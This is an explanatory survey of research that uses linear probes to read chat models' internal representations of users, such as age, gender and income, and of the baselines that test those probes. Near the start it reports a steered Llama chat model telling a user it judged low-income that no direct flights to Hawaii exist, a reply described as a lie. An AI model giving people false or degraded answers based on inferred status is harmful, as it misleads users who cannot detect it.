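# Internal user models in conversational language models and the probes that read them

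## What a user model is and how a probe reads one

A user model is a chat model's internal representation of the person it is talking to, such as their likely age, level of education or goal. If it exists, it is a by-product of learning to predict text, since what people write and how others answer them depend a good deal on who they are. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to read user models directly from the numbers a chat model computes while it runs, mostly with small classifiers called probes.

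A travel question shows why someone would want to read a chatbot's user model. In *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, the Harvard computer scientists Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) compare two answers to the same question from a user who lives in Boston and asks for the best way to get to Hawaii. When the chatbot's internal representation of the user's socioeconomic status is at "middle", the reply mentions plenty of airlines with direct or connecting flights. When it is at "low", the reply says there are no direct flights, only connections through cities such as Los Angeles or Seattle. Harvard Magazine's *A Dashboard for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an early public account of the case, called the second answer a lie.

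The example is based on *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which used LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chat model that Meta had released openly. The researchers set the status to "low" themselves by changing numbers inside the model, so the model did not infer it from anything the user wrote. The example therefore shows how the answer changes once the representation is in that state, but not how often an ordinary conversation puts it there. A user who got the second answer would have no way to tell that the model had represented their status as low.

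### The 2023 proposal, and why asking was not enough

The idea of looking for such a representation and showing it to people goes back to *The System Model and the User Model*, a speculative essay on interface design by Viégas and Wattenberg (2023). They conjectured that neural networks contain interpretable models of the world they deal with, and that it would be natural to display these models to users, as a car displays its speed on a dial. They thought two such models were important almost everywhere: the network's model of itself (the System Model) and its model of the person using it (the User Model).

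Their main example came from Portuguese, where a speaker usually has to pick a grammatical gender for the person addressed. ChatGPT used masculine forms for a user who wanted help choosing clothes for a formal event, then switched to feminine forms when she mentioned wearing a dress. Viégas and Wattenberg guessed that an internal gender feature had flipped, but conceded that word statistics alone could produce the switch, even in a giant Markov chain (a program that picks each word based on how often it has followed the preceding ones). They said they had found no specific evidence of a User Model in any large system. They also extended the idea beyond demographics. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had told a user "You have not been a good user", and they conjectured that this reflected some judgement of the person.

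In *Dashboards for AI*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) could cite the experiments of Chen and colleagues. They were also more confident that ChatGPT models gender regardless of language, writing that it "appears to", where in 2023 they would "speculate" that it does. However, Chen and colleagues' probes read a Llama model, not ChatGPT.

The 2023 essay left room for simply asking a chatbot what it takes the user to be, but warned that a system may hold information it "cannot or will not express". Chen and colleagues went further, citing earlier research to call language models "highly unreliable" at describing how they arrive at their output, because their explanations are often convincing but spurious. When the researchers asked LLaMa2Chat about the user, it declined to guess gender in 88% of conversations and socioeconomic status in 37%, and it named the right gender only 10% of the time.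 When they forced the reply to begin with words to the effect of "I think the gender of this user is", accuracy rose to 86%, against 94% for their best probe. Much of the failure was therefore due to trained refusal rather than missing information or a false explanation.

Newer evidence on self-report is more favorable, but mixed. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed the internal processing of one sentence out of nine in OLMo 3 32B, a model with public weights, and asked the model to identify the sentence. It was right 89.6% of the time when the disturbance entered at the first layer and 37.7% when it entered six layers later. A model can therefore report on its own internals, but its accuracy depends on details no user could know about.

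### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, each vector has 5,120 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (64 in OLMo 3 32B). Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it received, and this running total is called the residual stream. The hidden state, written h, is the vector for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token, and it generates the reply one token at a time in this way.

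A mechanism called attention lets each layer draw on earlier tokens when it updates a token, so the hidden state at the end of a conversation can carry traces of everything said before. Rubin and colleagues relied on this when they changed the vectors of a single sentence and read the effect at the last token of the prompt, well after the sentence had ended. A mention of rent arrears in someone's opening message could leave a trace in the same way. Probes on user models mostly read the last token before the reply because any information about the user that the model is going to use has to be available at or near that point.

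Most of the evidence on user models comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a probe needs access to the model's hidden states. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) points out that frontier systems don't provide this access.

### The logistic probe

A probe is a separate and very small model that researchers fit to hidden states while the language model itself stays fixed. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) starts its short history of the method with a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. The commonest kind is the logistic probe, which *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) writes in its usual form:

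p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one per entry of h, and b is a single number. To compute w·h, we multiply each entry of h by its weight and add up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), converts any score x to a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose hidden states had two entries instead of 5,120, and the probe should give the probability p that the user has a low income. Suppose also that training produces w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5. A conversation that leaves the model at h = (2, 1) gets the score 1.5×2 − 1×1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and p is sigmoid(1.5), or about 0.82. Another conversation, at h = (0.5, 1.5), gets 0.75 − 1.5 − 0.5 = −1.25, so p is about 0.22. The probe is called "linear" because the points with a score of zero, where p is 0.5, lie on a straight line. Moving h in the direction of w raises p, so researchers can try using w, or a similar vector, for steering.

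Researchers train the probe on hidden states with known labels. The loss for each example is −ln of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. For the first conversation above, the loss is 0.20 if the user's label is "low income" and 1.70 if it is not. The fitting procedure adjusts w and b to minimise the total loss over all examples, usually with an added penalty for large weights. Without that penalty, a probe with thousands of weights could come close to memorising a training set of only a few thousand conversations. Researchers then test the probe on conversations that were not in the training set.

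The probe is kept simple because a large classifier could infer the user's income from whatever traces of the conversation the vector holds, so its success would reveal little about the language model. A weighted sum is much less capable of such inference.

Probes are commonly extended to more than two classes in two ways. Chen and colleagues trained one probe per class, each separating its class from all the rest. If the probes for low, middle and high income give scores of 2, 1 and 0, the sigmoid turns these into 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. These add up to more than 2 because each is the probability for a separate yes-or-no question. Chen and colleagues point out that the "male" and "female" readings can therefore both be low or both be high. The alternative is a single probe over all the classes, like the nine-way one that Rubin and colleagues fitted to their nine sentences. It raises e to the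 power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the same scores become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which add up to 1.

### Who the user is, what the model believes, what the user wants

The labels a probe trains on determine what it learns to read. Chen and colleagues labelled each conversation with the attribute of its role-played user, so their accuracy figures measure how often the probe's reading matches that attribute. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue for reading who the model believes the user to be, for which no outside ground truth exists. They ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user and use the probabilities it gives to the answer letters as labels. "Belief" is shorthand for those probabilities. Holmov and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats beliefs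 as whatever helps to explain and predict behaviour, and the word need not imply anything more.

A model's representation of a user can differ from the user's true attributes. In a user study by Chen and colleagues, a man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the probe read him as female. The reading was wrong about the man but apparently right about the model, since it fitted the model's advice. The researchers saw this several times. A low score against users' true attributes may therefore mean either that the probe misread the model or that the model was wrong about the user.

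What the user wants can change with the next message, while age and education stay fixed during a conversation. Kwon built pairs of messages with identical endings, in which someone shares a finished birdhouse. One sender is proud of it and wants recognition, while the other asks for blunt criticism. There is also a difference between what the user wants and what the model believes the user wants. Kwon's labels record what the sender meant, by construction, whereas Holmov and colleagues' list of attributes includes the model's judgement of whether the user's intent is benign or adversarial.

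### Present, used, graded

A high probe score shows that information is present in the hidden state. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that a linear probe tests for this whether or not the model uses the information. For example, early in OLMo's training, Rubin and colleagues' probe found the disturbed sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). The probe scored 37.2% even before training, when the model's weights were all random.

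Viégas and Wattenberg asked whether a probe for wealth reads the user or only the user's words, "a world model or a word model". They compared "I have a Rolls-Royce car" with a sentence in which George says that his friend has one, and tried car brands from Kia upwards. They concluded that the probe did read the user, but their test used very short messages. The doubt remains for full conversations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) argues that the accuracies of Chen and colleagues cannot by themselves establish a user model, because the wording of their conversations reveals the attributes. This does not show that the model lacks one.

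Testing whether the model uses what a probe reads requires changing the representation and watching the output. The Hawaii answers are evidence of this kind, as is a demonstration by Holmov and colleagues in which changing the inferred income from middle to low moves travel recommendations towards cheaper options. Information can also be present without affecting the reply. In one small model, Kwon could use the hidden states to distinguish perfectly between users who wanted recognition and users who wanted criticism, yet only 65% of the default replies to those who wanted recognition left out unsolicited feedback.

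The remaining question is whether the representation is graded. This matters in practice because a system that is unsure what someone wants has a reason to ask first. In 2023, Viégas and Wattenberg suggested that a display might warn users when a system is confused about whether it is talking to an adult or a child. But a model that switches from "child" to "adult" between two messages may hold one firm value each time, so the switch alone does not show that the representation is graded. The 0.82 in the example above does not show this either, because it measures the probe's confidence in a label, which need not match any uncertainty in the language model.

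A probability distribution lists the possible values with a probability for each, adding up to 1. For the birdhouse message, it might be 0.9 for wanting recognition and 0.1 for wanting criticism. A point guess keeps only the most likely value, so it would be "recognition" whether the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.55 and 0.45.

Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, measures in bits how spread out a distribution is, with the sum running over the possible values. It is 0 when one value is certain, 0.47 for (0.9, 0.1), 0.99 for (0.55, 0.45) and 1 for an even split between two values. The maximum rises with the number of values, reaching 1.58 bits for three, so Holmov and colleagues report a normalised entropy, which puts attributes with two and with six possible values on the same scale.

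Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q), measures how far one distribution, p, is from another, q. It is zero when the two are equal and grows without limit as q's probability for an outcome that is likely under p approaches zero. It also depends on the order of the distributions. From (0.9, 0.1) to (0.55, 0.45) the divergence is 0.42 bits, and in the other direction it is 0.59. Holmov and colleagues use it in training by penalising the divergence between the answers a model gives when it has the conversation and the answers of a copy that receives only a compressed vector. Comparing only the top answers would have counted a copy at (0.55, 0.45) as a perfect match for a model at (0.9, 0.1).

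## Training a probe to read user attributes

Chen and colleagues' study, the source of the Hawaii answers, is the founding work on probing chat models for user attributes, and much of the later work uses its procedure. Each step involves a choice that affects what the final accuracy means.

### The procedure of the 2024 study

A probe needs labelled examples, but few published chats include the user's age and income. Chen and colleagues therefore had language models play particular kinds of users, and collected 13,900 conversations covering four attributes. Age had four categories (child, adolescent, adult and older adult), gender had two, and education and socioeconomic status had three each.

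A role-player can drop its role or play it too faintly to notice. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-4, a stronger model, infer the users' attributes from the conversations, and compared its answers with the assigned roles. Agreement means that the labels are sound and that the attribute is evident in the text.

They then ran LLaMa2Chat-13B over the conversations and saved the hidden state of a chosen token at every layer. For each category, they trained one logistic probe per layer on 80% of the conversations and held back the other 20%, with the same mix of categories in both parts. With 40 layers and twelve categories, this made 480 probes for each choice of token.

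Each attribute had about 3,500 conversations on average, which left about 700 for testing. Probe accuracy on these ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 across attributes and was lowest for gender.

### Which token and which layer

To get those accuracies, Chen and colleagues added the start of a reply after the user's last message, "I think the [attribute] of this user is", and read the hidden state at "is". The next word would naturally be the attribute's value, so whatever the model can work out about the attribute should be concentrated there. *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it*, a LessWrong post that repeats the age experiment on the small model Llama-3.2-3B, describes the added sentence as a way to encourage the model to consolidate its information about the user's age.

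Ordinary conversations don't contain the appended sentence. A reading taken after it shows what the model can conclude when prompted, but the model may not draw that conclusion while answering a question about flights. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a second set of probes at the end of the user's last message, with nothing appended, which they used for steering. The accuracies of these probes ranged from 0.91 to 0.96.

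Both ends of the range are two or three percentage points lower without the prompt. With test sets of this size, the standard error of an accuracy near 0.95 is about 0.8 percentage points, so this small drop is probably real. Most of the information that the first set of probes reads was already present before the prompt.

The choice of layer matters because information about the user can take many layers to reach the last token. Another LessWrong post, *What gives you away*, traced this in Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers. The post used pairs of messages that differed in one detail and copied hidden states from one run into the other, layer by layer. In early layers, the difference was at the changed words. For emojis and users' explicit statements about themselves, it reached the last token only around layer 16. A probe that reads the last token at layer 5 would miss these cues even though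 the model has already processed the words.

The best layer depends on the attribute, though. In the same model, *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that probes for the user's dialect peaked at layer 5, with an accuracy of 0.988. Dialect shows in nearly every word, so perhaps the model needs only a few layers to detect it. In practice, researchers train a probe at every layer and keep the most accurate one. If they choose it using the same conversations on which they report its accuracy, the reported figure will be slightly too high, though at accuracies around 0.95 there isn't much room for this.

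### Role-played users and real ones

I would expect a much larger cost from the role-play than from the token or the layer.

A model told to play a low-income user tends to fill the conversation with signs of low income, while a real low-income user may only ask for directions to a museum.

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, trained probes on conversations with real people who had reported their own demographics. The conversations came from PRISM (8,011 conversations by 1,500 participants from 75 countries) and the Community Alignment Dataset (26,521 English conversations by 1,220 participants in India and the United States). The probes read the last token at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

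The scores were far lower than for role-played users. Neplenbroek and colleagues report macro F1, which is the average of the scores for each category. Each category's score combines the share of its members that the probe finds with the share of the probe's guesses of that category that are right. With all categories in their natural proportions, the best probes reached about 40 out of 100. With two categories of equal size, where guessing gives about 50, the best reached about 70. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to read. Most probes still beat the baselines in some of the later layers, so the hidden states contained some information about the user.

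These results can't be compared directly with those of the 2024 study, because the models and the metric also differ. A low score may mean that the conversations reveal little about the users, rather than that the probes failed to read what the model had inferred. In the Community Alignment Dataset, about three quarters of the conversations open with a message that the organisers supplied. When Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a stronger model, to infer PRISM users' attributes from the text, it did better than always naming the most common category for only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency.

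Probes trained only on role-played users do carry over to some human writing. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, a 2025 workshop extension of the original study, Chen, Wu and colleagues applied such probes to Reddit comments by people who had stated their gender. The probes were right 89.5% of the time without further training. But Reddit comments aren't requests to an assistant, and people may reveal more about themselves when they talk to each other.

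Role-play can also add cues that no human user would produce, such as the habits of the model that wrote the conversations. *How High Is 0.6?* estimates that wording alone explains nearly all of the probes' accuracy on the 2024 conversations, as the next section discusses.

### What the categories leave out

Sorting users into a few categories makes the probes easy to train and the results easy to display, but it discards the order of the categories. A one-against-the-rest probe for middle income treats low and high income both as "not middle". If users' hidden states lay along a straight line from poor to rich, no such probe could pick out the middle, because the probe's score is a weighted sum, which can only rise or fall along a line. The probe can work only if the hidden states also differ in some other direction. When *Do LLMs change their minds* projected the hidden states for the age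 conversations onto two dimensions, the age groups formed a smooth progression, which suggests that the model represents age more continuously than the four labels do.

Each training conversation is also labeled either "adult" or "not adult", however ambiguous the text is, so the training data contain no examples where "uncertain" is the correct label. The data also include no users about whom nothing can be inferred.

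*What gives you away* retrained the probes on Llama-3.2-3B and tested them on an ordinary question with no clue to the user's gender. The gender probe gave "male" a probability of 0.94. Adding "As a dad of three" raised this to 0.996, while adding "As a mum of three" lowered it to 0.50. Before the sigmoid, the scores were 2.75 for the neutral question, 5.5 with the dad phrase and 0 with the mum phrase. Each phrase therefore moved the score by 2.75, in opposite directions, but the neutral question already scored so far on the male side that the mum phrase only brought the probability down to even. These are single phrases, and the author doubts that small differences between such readings would replicate. Still, the 0.94 reading clearly doesn't mean that the message held strong evidence about the user.

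One remedy is to give the probe a class for missing evidence. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained probes with one class for each value of an attribute and another for "no information". It ran them on short user introductions, each followed by the same kind of appended sentence. Such a probe can distinguish a user who reveals nothing about the attribute from one who gives conflicting signs, if the training data contain both.

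Chen and colleagues originally included non-binary users as a third gender category. They removed it after finding many problems in the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers, including a conflation of non-binary identity with sexual orientation. This avoided training a probe on a stereotype, but it meant that every user in the remaining data was labeled either male or female. The probes therefore had no examples of non-binary users to learn from, and a dashboard built on them can only place such a user between two labels that don't apply.

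### More models, and the effect of single words

The 2024 results came from one model, LLaMa2Chat. In the workshop extension, Chen and colleagues examined several open-weight chatbots and found linear directions for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in the residual stream of each. This makes it less likely that the user model is specific to that model.

To find out which words a reading depends on, they also deleted a single word from the user's input, ran the model again and recorded how much the probe's prediction changed. If deleting "retirement" from a message greatly lowers the reading for "older adult", the reading depended largely on that word. The method can miss important words when cues overlap. If a message mentions both retirement and grandchildren, deleting either one may change little, even though the two together determine the reading.

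*What gives you away* studied the same question by editing messages instead of deleting words. Its author used 48 neutral messages to build 520 pairs, with the two messages in each pair differing in one feature, such as slang, spelling or an emoji. Adding a single emoji flipped the gender reading in 15% of the relevant pairs, always from male to female. Moving the emoji to the middle of the message preserved 89% of the effect, so the effect wasn't mainly caused by the emoji being close to the token being read.

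Luxury terms such as "five-star" flipped the reading of socioeconomic status in 6 of 10 pairs, while budget terms such as "cheapest" flipped it in 1 of 16. Switching from American to British spelling barely changed the reading of any attribute. The pattern was similar in three larger models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, but the size of the effects varied. In two of them, the emoji's effect on the gender reading was less than half as large.

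A probe's readings also change as a conversation goes on. *Do LLMs change their minds* used 48 generated conversations in which one user took over from another of a different age, either openly or silently. The age reading changed almost at once when the new user announced the switch, and otherwise took up to two turns on average. The exact timing is uncertain because there were so few conversations.

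### From stated attributes to names and occupations

A probe trained on role-played conversations may pick up any of the hundreds of cues that the role-player includes. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) instead trained probes on short messages in which users state their attributes outright, then tested whether the same probes respond to users who don't state them.

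The training set had 2,500 synthetic messages, spread evenly over the combinations of male or female, Black or White, and rich or poor. Each one also mentioned someone else with different attributes, as in "I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so a probe that only detected the word "rich" would misclassify this user. Another 500 messages, taken from collections of factual and programming questions, disclosed nothing about the user. The researchers translated a quarter of all the messages into ten languages so that the probes would not depend on English. They fitted one logistic probe for each attribute at each layer, using the hidden state of the last token.

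The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen member of a category above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. When users stated an attribute, the AUC was at least 0.99 in the three larger models, Magistral 24B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, and 0.921 in OLMo2-1B. High scores are unsurprising in that case. The probes also remained accurate when users only implied their gender, for example by calling themselves a husband or wife, and lost little accuracy over more than five further turns.

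To test whether the probes transfer to names, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took the 50 most common first names for each gender and the 50 most common last names for Black and for White people from US Census records. They wrote 25 first-person messages for each name, like "My name's Connor, nice to meet you". In Magistral, the gender probe separated male from female first names with an AUC of 0.989, and the race probe separated Black from White last names with an AUC of 0.984. The other models showed the same pattern. Since these messages share no gender words with the training messages, the gender probe must be reading something more general than the phrases it was trained on.

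An AUC measures only the order of the scores. If a probe gave every female name a score of 0.90 for "male" and every male name 0.99, its AUC would be 1, even though it would classify everyone as male. The AUCs for names are therefore compatible with a strong male default like the one in Llama-3.2-3B, and they aren't directly comparable with the accuracies in the 2024 study.

*It's How You Ask* also gives a reason for caution about names. When the only clue was the name signed at the end of a message, its probes on Llama-3.2-3B recovered the name's gender with an accuracy of just 0.717, even though they were trained on that task. Model size alone is unlikely to explain the gap with Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's results, since their pattern held even in a model with one billion parameters. A more likely reason is that their messages were about little besides the name, while a sign-off follows a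 request about something else.

For occupations, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used 50 jobs from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, again with 25 messages each. They compared the gender reading for each job with the share of its workers who are women, and the class reading with the job's hourly wage. The table gives Spearman correlations, which are 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

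| Model | Gender reading and share of women | Class reading and hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.866 | 0.396 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.823 | 0.701 |
| Magistral 24B | 0.785 | 0.430 |

The gender readings closely follow the makeup of the workforce, but the class readings do so much less, except in GPT-OSS. A comparison with a survey in which 398 Americans rated 59 items, such as sports, foods and vehicles, gave similar results. GPT-OSS ordered 80.3% of the pairs of items as the respondents did for gender and race, and 68.3% for class, where chance would give 50%. When it ordered clothes by class, the figure was 51.2%, barely above chance.

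The associations probably come from the training text. In a sample of OLMo's public training corpus, the share of women among people described in each occupation correlated at 0.795 with the model's gender reading for that occupation. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe this only as a correlation because they did not retrain a model on altered text.

The occupation results bear on whether a user model is graded, because the readings rise roughly in step with the share of women in each job rather than simply sorting jobs into male and female. We would expect this if the model represented something like the probability that a nurse or a plumber is a woman, but a model that merely associated some jobs more strongly with women would produce the same ranking. A rank correlation can't distinguish the two because it doesn't test whether a job that is 70% female gets a reading near 0.7. The occupation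 messages were also all in the first person, so on their own they can't separate a user who is a nurse from a conversation that mentions nursing.

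## Checking that a probe reads more than the user's wording

Chen and colleagues generated conversations for their probes by giving role-players instructions such as "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender". Half of the age prompts added that any age the user mentioned should be a number, and about a third of the education prompts invited the user to talk about diplomas or degrees. A program that only counts words could label many of these conversations correctly. A probe with an accuracy of 0.95 might therefore be detecting the words "my diploma", which attention has carried to the last token, rather than an inference the model has made about the user.

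The model computes its hidden state from the text, so the hidden state can't hold more information about a particular user than the text reveals. But the model can combine scattered hints and apply what it learned in training about who tends to say what. The practical test is whether a probe does better than a simple classifier trained on the same conversations and labels without a language model.

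### Floor, ceiling and headroom

In *How High Is 0.6?*, the independent researcher Pranjal Garg turns this comparison into a scale. The floor is the score a classifier reaches from a simple description of the input. The ceiling is the score that the full input would allow an ideal reader, and the gap between the two is the headroom. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

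U is 0 for a probe that matches the floor, 1 for one that reaches the ceiling, and negative for one that falls below the floor.

For conversations, Garg built the text floor from single words, pairs of words and runs of two to four characters, giving more weight to those that are rare across the dataset. Garg tried linear and nonlinear classifiers on these features, and the linear one always performed best. The ceiling is harder to estimate because nobody knows how much an ideal reader could infer from a chat. Garg set it to 1, which can make a positive U too low but not too high. A weak text classifier, however, makes the floor too low and U too high, so U is approximate.

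The scale can also provide evidence in a probe's favor. Garg applied it to probes that predict the coordinates of named places from the hidden states of Llama-2-70B, scored by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions explain. For places around the world, the spelling of the names alone gives 0.61 and the probe gives 0.91, so U is 0.30/0.39, or 0.77. For places in New York City, spelling gives 0.33 and the probe gives 0.36, so U is only 0.04. The world probe therefore clearly goes beyond spelling, even though spelling explains more of the variation for the world than for New York.

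*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler rule. A probe counts as evidence about the model only if it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label. The result is the probe's lead, in percentage points, over the stronger of the two.

### The user-attribute probes against the floor

For example, the text floor for gender is 0.92, which leaves headroom of 0.08. The probe that Chen and colleagues trained after the appended sentence reached 0.94, so U is 0.02/0.08 = 0.25, or 0.27 from Garg's unrounded figures. But the 95% confidence interval for the floor runs from 0.89 to 0.94. A floor of 0.89 would give a U of 0.45, and a floor of 0.94 would give 0. Chen and colleagues tested the gender probes on 480 conversations, so the probe's lead of two percentage points over the floor is about ten conversations.

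| Attribute | Text floor (95% interval) | Probe after the appended sentence | Probe at the end of the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every probe applied after the appended sentence scores within the floor's interval. Every end-of-message probe scores below the floor, and those for age and education score below the whole interval. The text classifier did about as well when Garg gave it only the user's turns, so the cues are in the role-played user's messages and not just in the assistant's replies.

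A probe can score below the floor even though the hidden state comes from the same words. The text classifier is given every word of the conversation, but a single vector need not preserve them all, especially since conversations average 7.5 turns. The hidden state could have lost some cues and still contain information that the text features lack. To check for this, we can train one classifier on the text features and the hidden state together and see whether it beats one trained on the text features alone. Garg did this for a model that plays the board game Othello. Adding the hidden state didn't improve accuracy when each square was labeled black, white or empty, but improved it by 0.18 when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty". Among user attributes, gender would be the best one to test this way because it has the most headroom.

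### How much of the floor is style

GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat played the users. When Garg trained the text classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its score fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. The released data have no Llama-2-Chat conversations for education. Garg concludes that the classifier was partly picking up the style of the model that wrote the conversation rather than the user's attribute.

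That is plausible for age and socioeconomic status, where a classifier trained and tested only on Llama-2-Chat conversations scores 0.93 and 0.97 respectively, so switching generators lowers the score by five and seven percentage points. For gender, the classifier scores only 0.77 even within Llama-2-Chat's conversations, because the users in them reveal less about their gender, and switching generators barely lowers the score. Differences in topic between the two generators could also account for some of the drop.

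A comparison with GPT-4 supports Garg's view in the case of age. When Chen and colleagues checked their labels, GPT-4 agreed with the assigned age group in only 88% of conversations, and most disagreements were between neighboring groups, such as children and adolescents. The text classifier matched the assigned group 98% of the time. Counting words is hardly a better way to judge age than reading the conversation, as GPT-4 does, but the classifier was trained on labeled examples, so it could learn how these particular role-players distinguish a child from an adolescent. A probe trained on the same labels can learn this too.

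### What the re-analysis implies about user models

The published accuracies don't show whether LLaMa2Chat has a user model. Its probes would score around 0.98 on these conversations if the model clearly represented each user's age, but they could also score that high if it merely carried the word "grandchildren" to the last token. Because accuracy can rise only another 0.02, no probe accuracy could separate the two cases. Garg reaches the same conclusion and adds that a real test would need data in which the wording doesn't cue the attribute.

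The test text must contain clues, since otherwise no model could infer anything, but they should be clues that a classifier can't learn to use from the probe's own training data. For example, the probes that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained on explicit statements generalized to first names, whereas a word-counting classifier with the same training would have little basis for inferring anything from "Connor" if it had never seen the name before.

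Chen and colleagues' test on Reddit comments is also closer to what we need, because the commenters weren't role-playing. In the 2024 study, Chen and colleagues used five comments from each of 3,044 people and reported a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for men and for women) of 0.85 with the appended sentence and 0.70 at the end of the message. Garg's re-analysis doesn't cover this test. A text classifier trained on the role-played conversations and run on the same comments would provide the missing baseline. If it scored near 0.5, the 0.85 would be good evidence that the model contributes something.

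### Whether rising accuracy with depth answers the objection

Chen and colleagues found that their probes generally became more accurate from the early layers to the later ones, which they took as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text.

An experiment by Kwon gives this some support. In a deliberately flawed version of the birdhouse messages, distinctive words revealed the sender's intent, and a probe on the small model Qwen2.5-3B scored 1.00 at every layer. Kwon then varied the wording and tested the probe on phrasings it hadn't seen. Its accuracy fell to 0.74 at layer 6 but was still 1.00 at layer 24. Accuracy was therefore the same at every layer when the probe could rely on word cues, but rose between layers 6 and 24 when the model had to work out the intent.

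However, accuracy could also rise across layers even if only the user's words reached the probe. The raw text is present from the first layer, but the experiments on Llama-3.2-3B showed that some cues take many layers to reach the token where the probe reads. Kwon's telltale words came shortly before the end of a brief message, but in the role-played conversations such words may be several turns back. The rise is therefore weak evidence for a user model. It would be much stronger evidence if the probes clearly beat the text floor, but they don't, even at their best layers.

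### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Researchers use several other checks, and each one catches a different mistake.

The easiest check is to shuffle the labels at random, retrain the probe and test it again. Any remaining success must come from chance or from a flaw in the procedure, such as near-copies of the same conversation in the training and test sets. With 120 messages, the best of Kwon's shuffled probes scored between 0.56 and 0.61 depending on the layer, so a score of 0.58 from a real probe would not have been evidence of a real signal. With more data, the shuffled scores should settle close to chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows this on parity, the task of tracking whether a count is odd or even. Over ten shuffles, the shuffled probes averaged between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes scored at least 0.9997.

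Shuffling the labels doesn't control for wording. It also breaks the link between the words and the labels, so a classifier that only counts words passes this check as easily as a probe.

A more targeted version shuffles labels only within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* applies it to probes that predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will lead to the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers shuffled labels among states at the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but removes any other link between the states and success. All 50 real probes beat these controls, by an average of about 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other. For user attributes, the natural way to group examples would be by topic. If gender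 probes do no better than controls with labels shuffled within each topic, they are reading the topic.

A control task tests whether the probe is doing the learning itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used probes for part-of-speech tagging, which means labeling each word with one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so the probe could learn the tags only by memorizing words. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

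On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The more powerful probe was only negligibly better at the real task but much better at memorizing. This is the main empirical reason to prefer linear probes.

Hewitt and Liang also found that comparing layers by accuracy can mislead. A probe on ELMo's second layer reached 96.6% accuracy, slightly lower than on the first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. They suggest that individual words are easier to identify in the first layer and that the probe uses this. A difference in accuracy between layers may therefore reflect how easily the probe can identify words, which is another reason not to rely on the depth argument.

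User attributes belong to whole conversations rather than to words, so a control task for them would need a different design. One option is to assign a random gender to each of the 101 topics that GPT-4 found in the gender conversations and see how well a probe learns the assignment. But the probe isn't always the cause of low selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which reads a language model through a trained prompt instead of a separate classifier, reports 74.48% on a random-tag task. That is less than 20 percentage points below its real accuracy, even though its other tests suggested that the method learns little by itself. This is probably because the hidden states already identify each word, which makes the random task easier too.

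### Held-out wording and held-out cues

Researchers can test whether a probe relies on wording by keeping some phrasings out of its training set. Kwon wrote eight phrasings of each intent, trained on seven and tested on the eighth. The intent probe passed, while a classifier that counted words scored 0.48 on the unseen phrasing, no better than guessing. Because this baseline was near chance, a probe could outperform it by nearly the full range between chance and a perfect score.

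Garg found the same pattern in published probes for whether a statement is true. A text classifier trained on statements comparing two numbers scored 0.49 on statements about Spanish–English translation, while the published probes scored 0.97.

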